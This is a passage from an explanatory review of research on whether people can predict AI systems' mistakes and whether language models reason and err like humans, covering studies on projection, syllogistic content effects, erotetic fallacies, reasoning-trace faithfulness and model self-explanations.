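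The random swaps make the scores harder to interpret. If they reversed the order of 30% of the test pairs, even someone who knew that the algorithm used likes would score only 70%. The researchers do not report how many posts they swapped, so we can't tell how close participants came to the highest possible score. The swaps also made the rule harder to find. One participant first guessed, nearly correctly, that the algorithm separated news from opinion, but dropped the idea when the noisy rankings contradicted it.

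We can avoid this problem by looking only at the ten algorithms that were aligned but failed another criterion. Their rankings had no added noise, so someone who found the rule could have scored close to 100%, but people scored no higher than about 62% on any of them. Noise alone therefore can't explain the low scores, and the evidence is stronger for the first two criteria than for the third.

People can also score well for the wrong reasons. In these posts, ranking by likes gave the same order as ranking by replies, retweets or views, so participants who named the wrong measure scored just as well. Two participants predicted the pronoun ranking almost perfectly by placing posts from certain days lower. Such shortcuts would fail on a counterfactual question. For example, someone who thinks retweets determine the ranking would wrongly expect a post to rise if it gained retweets.

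Shortcuts like these also affected the design of the experiment. In an earlier version, people were unexpectedly good at predicting a ranking based on likes divided by views. The researchers found that participants could have done this using other features that gave a similar order. They then ran a larger study without that ranking and two others that were hard to classify. Leaving these out was reasonable, but the earlier result means that a designer can't always tell from the criteria alone how well people will predict an algorithm.

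The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Participants never had to choose between two posts with similar rankings. They also predicted only what the algorithm would do, not where it would go wrong. Popowski and colleagues say that their theory would need to be extended to cover errors, which often depend on how a system works inside. For example, someone can know that a network ranks posts by toxicity without knowing that it mistakes a particular kind of joke for an insult.

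### Expecting machines to find hard what people find hard

One way to predict a machine's failures is to assume that it will struggle with the same problems as people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard they were for people. It failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard questions.

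Researchers asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly. On average, people gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy questions and too low for the hard ones. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. As the questions got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT.

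Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection with a simple formula:

*perceived difficulty* = λ × *difficulty for people* + (1 − λ) × *difficulty for the AI*

The parameter λ is 0 for someone who does not project and 1 for someone who judges entirely by what people find hard. Suppose 80% of people get a question wrong, but the AI has a 20% chance of doing so. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would rate the question's difficulty for the AI at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50.

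People may have treated ChatGPT much as they would treat a person who was good at mathematics. Difficulty affected their estimates for ChatGPT less than their estimates for a person, which could mean that people project only partly. But they also expected ChatGPT to be better at mathematics, and difficulty makes less difference to someone very able. Among the participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for a person fell almost as slowly with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT.

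They also learned from its answers as if it were a person. Seeing it fail a question lowered their expectations for another question more if the first was easy for people, and seeing it succeed raised them more if the first was hard. This makes sense with a student, because one who can't do simple multiplication probably can't do algebra, but it made little sense with ChatGPT 3.5, which was about as likely to fail an easy question as a hard one.

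ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. Current models would probably get nearly all of these questions right, and a model that is always right is easy to predict whatever people assume about it. But people might still project on harder tasks, and whether this misleads them depends on the machine. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and they were more accurate on the questions that human experts judged easier and more feasible. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so an expert's judgment of a question's difficulty is a better basis for deciding which of these predictions to trust.

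Projection works when a machine fails on the problems that people find hard, which is part of error likeness. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that on tasks where both people and recent language models made mistakes, the mistakes fell into similar categories. But the order of the tasks affected the models less, and less consistently, than it affected people. A user who recognised the kinds of mistakes a model makes could therefore still be wrong about when it would make them.

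### Why a stronger model can do worse

People usually see a language model answer only a few questions before they decide what else to use it for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people generalize from these answers the human generalization function, written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). It gives how likely a person thinks the model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x′*.

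The paper gives an example of how a stronger model can do worse in use because its errors are not the ones people expect. One model can answer every arithmetic question but nothing else. Another can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but gets questions about single-variable calculus wrong. Nobody would expect this of a person, because students learn single-variable calculus first. A user who sees the stronger model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus might therefore use it for all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions about each, only two-thirds of the answers will be right. The weaker model will be right every time if the user realises that it can only do arithmetic and asks it nothing else.

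To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. For example, few people would treat a correct answer about a television comedy as evidence of skill at arithmetic.

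The changes that people did make were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's estimates. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that didn't, BERT identified them correctly about 81% of the time. A simple program that used only whether the model people were judging had got the earlier answer right managed 60%.

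Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of real people to see how well eight language models met people's expectations. They scored each prediction as follows:

*score* = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's estimated confidence that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The parameter α sets how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer compared with trusting a right one. If α is 1, the two matter equally, and a person should use the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. If α is 99, they should use it only when they are more than 99% sure it is right. The table shows average scores for three of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

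| Language model | Used above 50% confidence | Used above 90% | Used above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the highest score when the two kinds of mistake mattered equally, but the lowest when wrong answers were penalized heavily. This is probably because a model that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to trust it, including on questions it will get wrong. For example, after Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question about how much of their income people spend, participants became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

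The reversal at 99% reflects only a small difference in people's confidence. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca means that people would be only about one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's. The researchers estimated this from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions of what people would think, and all of the models are now old. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but these results are only weak evidence of how often that happens.

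They also don't show that a human-like model would do better, since none of the eight was designed to be one. But they do suggest that likeness would help if it meant that a model could do everything people consider easier than the tasks it has already done. Users could then safely generalise from a few examples, however the model arrived at its answers.

### When a human manner misleads

A machine can seem human without reasoning or failing like a person. Designers often give chatbots names and have them reply in friendly sentences, which might lead people to wrongly expect them to think and fail as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in another experiment, using easy mathematics problems, which people got right 78% of the time, and hard ones, which they got right 23% of the time. The AI got 66% of each kind right, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard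 ones to the AI.

The researchers presented the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, they called the same AI a "black box" and avoided comparing it to a person. Participants assigned 60 problems to either the AI or a person and saw each result. They then chose who should do a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems. The table shows their choices and the average number of correct answers each would produce.

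| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 | Chosen with "Morgan" | Chosen with the "black box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |

With Morgan, more people used the AI for everything, even though they had seen enough results to know this was a mistake. They seem to have reasoned that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects completely will never settle on using the AI for only one kind of problem, because they think whoever is better at one kind must be better at both.

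This experiment had only 117 people, and some of its results are more reliable than others. In an earlier sample of 309, people also used the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected that those participants had misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and tried again. The black box also made people less confident in the AI from the start, which could have made them use it less without affecting projection. The difference in how often people used the AI for everything remained after the researchers adjusted for initial confidence.

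In a field experiment, judging an AI by a human standard led people to use it too little. Dewey is a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a stored answer that people have checked. It is usually helpful, but it sometimes picks a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real answers that parents rated as equally useless, even though one answer misunderstood the question in a more reasonable way. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where to install the seat is useless but understandable. A reply about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

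In one experiment, 905 parents or people expecting a child saw a chatbot give three helpful answers and then two useless ones. Their confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further when the useless answers were strange than when they were reasonable. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on use is less certain than the effect on which link people chose.

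It is reasonable to lose confidence in a person who answers a question about car seats with advice about baby food. A strange mistake by Dewey is a much weaker reason to doubt its other answers, because Dewey compares texts in its own way. Better wording would not have solved this problem, because the parents needed to know that Dewey looks up stored answers. They would then have known what kind of mistake to expect and that a mistake would usually be obvious.

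Fluent writing can hide mistakes as well as make them seem more human. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated answers from language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could mask factual errors. These features often signal care and knowledge in a person, because writing a long answer with references takes effort, but a language model can produce them even when its facts are wrong. Users are most likely to assume these features mean the same thing in a model when its designers have copied how people talk but not which tasks people find hard.

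### Predicting a machine and choosing to use it

Strange mistakes do not always discourage people from using an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a row of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

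People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage, as they had in Dreyfuss and Raux's work.

There may still have been an effect. The estimate is uncertain enough that errors on easy diagrams could plausibly have reduced bids by about three cents more than errors on hard ones, which is as much as two extra errors did. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams also became less positive about AI in general on a questionnaire. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. The researchers had not planned this comparison,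 but the result would make sense if people who follow AI have already learned to expect strange failures.

The researchers suggest that people care about how clearly they can see a pattern of mistakes as well as whether it matches their expectations. Their example is a calculator, which is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, a pattern of failing on simple cases was about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complicated ones. The parents who saw Dewey's mistakes had no such pattern to notice. This could explain why strange errors reduced reliance in one experiment and had little effect in the other, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

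Average bids are a poor measure of whether people can predict the tool. Of the eight new diagrams, two were easy, two were hard and the rest were in between. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid little for the easy ones and a lot for the hard ones, and someone who had learned the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Both could understand the tool perfectly and still have the same average bid as someone who had learned nothing and bid the same amount every time.

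This design could come close to settling the dispute if participants also predicted which of the new diagrams the tool would get wrong. Unlike the other experiments, it varies how human the mistakes are while keeping their pattern about equally easy to see. Supporters of the first view should expect people to predict the mistakes better when the tool fails on hard diagrams, while the third view suggests that they would soon predict both patterns equally well. Participants did make such predictions during the demonstration, for a bonus of 10 cents each, but Anthis and colleagues report only the bids and questionnaires.

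## Do language models already reason and err as people do?

People often expect machines to find the same problems difficult as they do, and this expectation misled them about ChatGPT 3.5. Yet on some reasoning problems, language models make the same mistakes as people. If this overlap is reliable, designers could use theories of human error to predict machine error too. For example, they could use Johnson-Laird's program to find questions that people get wrong, and expect a language model to give the same wrong answers.

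Predicting a language model's errors from human errors requires only that the two make similar mistakes, but the predictions would be more dependable if they also reasoned in similar ways. If a model reaches its wrong answers by the same steps as people, a theory of those steps should also predict its errors on questions that nobody has tried. If the model has only picked up common wrong answers from its training text, the predictions could fail on unfamiliar questions.

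### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People reason better when their existing beliefs support the right answer than when they conflict with it, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people think that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept the conclusion when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the two arguments have the same form and neither is valid. In one early experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

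Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in language models, and later extended the work to models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. There were three tasks:

- Completing a comparison. After "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", the choice was between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles".
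- Judging whether a syllogism is valid.
- The Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one should turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break it. People often choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

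On the comparisons, people and models were usually right whether or not the answer was believable. On the syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. On the card task, people did no better than chance overall. The models mostly did better, and three of the five were clearly more accurate with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

People and models also tended to get the same syllogisms wrong, which is stronger evidence that they err alike than these averages, which could hide different mistakes. The overlap held even among syllogisms that were alike in validity and believability, so a general preference for believable conclusions would not explain it.

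### Placing language models among human reasoners

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people. They removed the influence of belief by using unrelated terms in the syllogisms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers.

One syllogism tested on both people and PaLM 2 has the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist who doesn't bake. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. Only 3% of people's answers gave this conclusion, and PaLM 2 also did very badly at every size tested. Like people, it tended to put the terms of a conclusion in the order suggested by the premises, even though this cue is logically irrelevant.

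The syllogisms that were hard for PaLM 2 were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that most people get wrong. The best model was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Those figures cover only the 27 syllogisms that have a definite conclusion. For the other 37, the right answer is that nothing follows, and PaLM 2 almost never gave it. A model that was right on 75% of the first group and none of the second would be right on only 32% of all 64. People are also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so. PaLM 2's failure was partly due to the prompt, because Eisape and colleagues got this answer more often when they asked in another way.

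To interpret the results, the researchers ran mReasoner, the program based on mental model theory, with 923 combinations of settings. One dimension accounted for 77% of the differences between the sets of answers, and it mainly reflected how often the program searched for counterexamples. Larger PaLM 2 models were closer to the end with frequent searches. This held even when the researchers excluded correct answers, so the larger models' greater accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

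Larger models' position on this dimension does not show that they look for counterexamples, because any set of answers has a position on it, including answers from a program that follows logical rules or estimates probabilities. Eisape and colleagues say that their interpretation assumes language models use the same strategies as people. A reasoner who searched for counterexamples should also find fairly often that no conclusion follows from the premises.

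### Newer models

Those models are now years old, but researchers have found related effects in later ones. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that content effects extend to many other forms of argument. In 2026, the organisers of an international competition asked teams to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. They lowered a system's score if believability affected its answers, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry that used formal verification to help reduce this effect.

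Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, have more opportunity to correct a first impression, but they don't always do so. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested them on sentences with nested clauses. In one, the grammar made clear that a teacher was reading a mailman their rights. Google's Gemini replied that nobody in the sentence was doing this, apparently because teachers don't normally read people their rights. Claude worked through the grammar and answered correctly.

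*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) looked at the length of reasoning traces instead of the answers. It used comparative illusions, such as "more people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine but have no clear meaning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more about these than about similar sentences that made sense. People also find comparative illusions harder to process, so the longer traces may parallel human effort. But these sentences also give a model more possible meanings to write about.

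### Hurrying to an answer

A designer who knows about content effects can expect belief to interfere with logic, but can't predict which wrong conclusion will follow. The more specific erotetic theory of reasoning holds that people treat information as raising a question, then treat the next piece of information as the answer. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives an example. A hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It contains an ace. Does it contain a queen?

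Most people say yes. The theory explains their mistake in three steps:

1. The first statement raises a question: is this the hand with the ace and queen, or the one with the king and jack?
2. The second statement mentions an ace, so people take it to mean the hand with the ace and queen.
3. That hand has a queen, so they conclude that there is a queen.

But the hand could contain a king, a jack and an ace, with no queen. People can avoid the mistake by first asking whether the hand with the king and jack might also have an ace. This leaves three possibilities: an ace and a queen; a king, a jack and an ace; or a king and a jack without an ace. Learning that there is an ace rules out only the last. In the theory's terms, a conclusion that still holds after all further questions like this is in "erotetic equilibrium", and it is always valid.

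Johnson-Laird's theory predicts the same mistake, because people's mental model of the king and jack leaves out whether there is an ace. A language model that makes the mistake therefore fits both theories. The erotetic theory also predicts that people will make the mistake less often if they hear about the ace first, since they can't treat a statement as the answer to a question that nobody has raised yet. Experiments support this prediction.

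The same steps that lead people into fallacies often lead them to correct conclusions. Suppose that if a hand has an ace then it also has a king, and that it has an ace. People take the first statement as raising the question of whether the hand has both an ace and a king or has no ace. They take the second as the answer, and correctly conclude that there is a king. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that a language model could therefore learn people's fallacies from examples of good reasoning, without seeing many examples of bad reasoning.

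They ran their own test of 61 problems, in which GPT-3 produced a fallacy that the theory predicted 18% of the time and GPT-4 did so 34% of the time. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers (64%) than GPT-3 (56%). On these figures, predicted fallacies made up about two-fifths of GPT-3's wrong answers and nearly all of GPT-4's. However, the test covered only three models from one company, and most of its problems came from experiments that may have been described in the models' training data.

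### A larger share of errors, or more errors?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, ran a much larger test. They used a computer version of the erotetic theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicted a fallacy, and set the problems in invented situations to make them unfamiliar. In one, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that cosmic dust grants immortality. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that vital mercury affects spirits.

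The researchers gave these problems to 38 language models, up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured each model's capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The more capable a model was, the larger the share of its wrong answers that matched the theory's predictions.

This does not mean that more capable models make more human-like errors. In this table of invented numbers, both of the stronger models have a larger share of predicted fallacies than the weaker one, but only one of them produces more:

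| Out of 100 problems | Weaker model | Stronger model A | Stronger model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Predicted fallacies | 15 | 24 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers | 25% | 40% | 50% |

Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's capability and either its total number of fallacies or its accuracy. If accuracy stays the same while fallacies make up a growing share of wrong answers, the number of fallacies should grow too, but any such trend was too weak to detect. A designer can use the number to estimate how often to expect a fallacy, and the share to estimate how likely a wrong answer is to be one.

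The correlation was also modest, at 0.36, so capability accounts for about 13% of the variation in how the models ranked. Accuracy is hard to interpret too, because any answer that followed from the premises counted as correct, and a model could score well by repeating a premise. Nobody gave the 383 problems to people, so the "human-like" errors are those that a theory predicts people would make, and theories of reasoning have a mixed record of predicting what people do.

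A second result makes the parallel more convincing. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises, many of the models' fallacies disappeared, as people's do. For example, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers. The effect was statistically significant for most of the models.

### Counting pulleys

People also reason by imagining how things move. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested whether language models do something similar, using pulley problems adapted from research on mental simulation. The models had to estimate mechanical advantage, the factor by which a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person pulls the rope half as hard but twice as far. The models received each pulley diagram as the code that would draw it.

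In the first experiment, the mechanical advantage was always between 1 and 5, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right 23–26% of the time. Their estimates mostly depended on the number of pulleys and hardly at all on irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Counting pulleys is a reasonable but imperfect shortcut, because some pulleys change the rope's direction without reducing the force.

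The next two experiments tested whether the models could tell how the parts worked together. When one system worked and the other was a jumble of the same parts, the models chose the working one 81% of the time. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three. When the parts of the nonworking system were connected but pulling the rope had no effect on the weight, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance.

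Someone who followed the rope from one pulley to the next, as Hegarty's participants seemed to do, would notice that the force never reached the weight, so the results suggest that these models were not simulating the system. But Robertson and Wolff did not give the problems to people. People might also struggle to picture a pulley system from lines of code, and they might count pulleys too. All the models they tested are now old.

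### What people say and what models write

Researchers can also look for similarities in process by comparing models' reasoning traces with what people say when they think aloud. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, using 30 problems, 1,346 recordings of people and 450 traces from 15 language models. GPT-4.1 marked each appearance of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal, or assessing one's own ability.

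Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and most appeared more often there, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The exceptions were awareness of one's own abilities and of the situation, which were more common in people. For instance, in a problem about a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts, a participant talked about why quick replies mattered to them, while a model analysed the friendship step by step from the outside.

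People and models differed more clearly when their reasoning went wrong. People sometimes said they were bad at that kind of problem, and their logical coherence, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For the models, the gap was only 0.18. The models' incorrect traces contained much less checking of individual steps, but a reader would have to notice that the checking was missing. A person who judges a trace as they would judge a colleague's explanation could easily miss the failure.

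People and models also differed on problems with no clear method or answer. People considered their goals and the limits of their knowledge more on these problems than on well-defined ones, while models considered them less. Li and colleagues think this may be because developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Some of these differences could arise because the people spoke and the models wrote, since people thinking aloud often skip steps they know well. A language model also did the marking, and may have detected some elements more easily in another model's tidy prose than in a transcript of someone talking. More fundamentally, the comparison is between reports of reasoning, and a model's trace can contain all the right elements even if the model does not use them to reach its answer.

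### Can a model's own account help people predict it?

An explanation that doesn't faithfully describe a language model's reasoning can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. But an explanation can also make their predictions worse. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a language model explains that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

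*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. The judge, another language model (GPT-5-mini), read a passage, a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the judge's accuracy.

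| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning written before the answer helped most. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and after seeing it, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

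But much of this benefit came from learning about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama and 18.2 points on average when it was predicting the other two models. A judge that understands a passage better will be better at predicting any competent reader of it.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people predicted how GPT-4, described to them as a robot, would answer yes-or-no questions. A question such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car was followed by a variation, such as whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted more accurately when they could read GPT-4's explanations, and their written reasons suggest that they used those explanations.

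Explanations also helped language models acting as judges. The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, perhaps because the stronger judge already predicted fairly well without help. This time, reasoning written before the answer was no better than a justification written afterwards. Some of the gain may have come from the judges being more willing to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored only about 41% without an explanation, below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because it often decided that it couldn't tell.

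The questions in these studies were fairly ordinary. People need explanations more when a model does something strange, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five language models as judges. Explanations from models without special training did not improve the judges' predictions. Explanations from models trained to explain their behaviour helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong. People might react like either group of judges, so this result needs to be tested with people.

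### Can readers follow a reasoning trace?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning trace affect what comes later. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on easy math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write the next part again. Then they showed 80 people a later sentence and its changed version, and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would cause the change.

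Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. Neither taking more time nor having experience with AI helped. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Participants were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% of the time on Qwen3's.

One question shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the earlier sentence was removed, the model went on to plan its approach instead. A reader might naturally guess that the model relied on an earlier sentence giving the distance, but removing that sentence changed nothing because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

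These results are good evidence that people can't tell what makes a model write one sentence after another, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how it reached its answer. A reader could see that the total depends on the distance and still fail this question, because the test counts a sentence as unimportant if the model can get the same information elsewhere. Levy and colleagues did not ask people to predict the model's answers, so their findings are compatible with Hong and Roth's.

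Sometimes, though, the answer does not come from the visible reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers to counting problems. In 434 of them, a reader could not have derived the answer from the text. Some traces described the task without counting, some broke off early, and others contradicted the answer or only confirmed a number that had appeared before the counting began. Traces that ended in correct answers had the same problem. A reader looking for the mistake behind a wrong answer might find none in the trace, or might correct a step that had no effect on the answer.

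### Do similar errors show similar processes?

The best argument that language models already reason and err as people do is how specific the similarities are. The models give some of the same wrong answers as people to particular syllogisms, and their mistakes also depend on the order of the premises. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that this is to be expected, because if the same steps produce good and bad reasoning, a system that learns the good reasoning will also pick up the fallacies. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* describes research that found a group of components that a language model uses to solve syllogisms, and other components that interfere by bringing in beliefs about the subject. Psychologists describe content effects in people in broadly the same way.

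However, psychologists can't infer a single process from a wrong answer, even a person's. They have at least three explanations for why people conclude that some of the architects are not chefs, and a language model that gives the same answer could be using any of these processes or none of them. Language models also learn from text full of people's conclusions, so a model might learn which conclusions usually appear after which premises and reproduce common mistakes through steps that no psychologist has described. PaLM 2's tendency to avoid answering that nothing follows, and the counting answers that don't come from the visible reasoning, suggest that a model can make errors similar to people's and still behave quite differently in other ways.

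The second argument is stronger at present, because the first depends mostly on matching answers. Evidence from inside the models could change this, and Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test requires such evidence for the same reason. Until there is more of it, theories of human error are better for choosing what to test than for predicting the results. A designer can give a language model the king-and-ace problem in a thousand different wordings, which would be impossible with one person, and see how often it chooses the ace. The designer would have to repeat the test for each new model, because scores can differ widely. On Richardson and colleagues' problems, which were designed using the erotetic theory to lead people into errors, one language model was right 19% of the time and another 92%.

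## Can people correct a system designed this way?

To correct an AI system, a person has to notice a mistake, and the system has to learn the right thing from the person's response. Even if a taster spots a wrong rating from the wine classifier and changes it, the classifier might learn something the taster did not intend.

### Predicting a price and catching a bad one

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works catch more of its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the weights, while others had a "black box" that showed only its price. The two-feature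 and eight-feature models gave the same prices for nearly all of the apartments, so the conditions differed mainly in what participants saw.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better by accepting the model's price.

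The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced it far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

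One possible reason is that participants in these two experiments had to predict the model's price just before they gave their own. Those who could see the weights predicted a very high price and may have stayed close to it. Those with a black box predicted lower prices, apparently because they assumed the model would also treat the apartment as unusual. This projection made their predictions of the model less accurate, but it may have helped them correct it.

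In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, participants didn't have to predict the model's price, but those who saw the weights again did worse, so having to predict it in earlier experiments can't fully explain the effect. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people moved further from the model's bad price, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

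A designer can show such a message only if something identifies the unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second program to do this, although it would not help with mistakes on cases that look ordinary. They also point out that they designed the odd apartment by looking at the weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the model's predicted price. Visible weights can therefore help people search for a model's failures, even if they distract people pricing one apartment after another.

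### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

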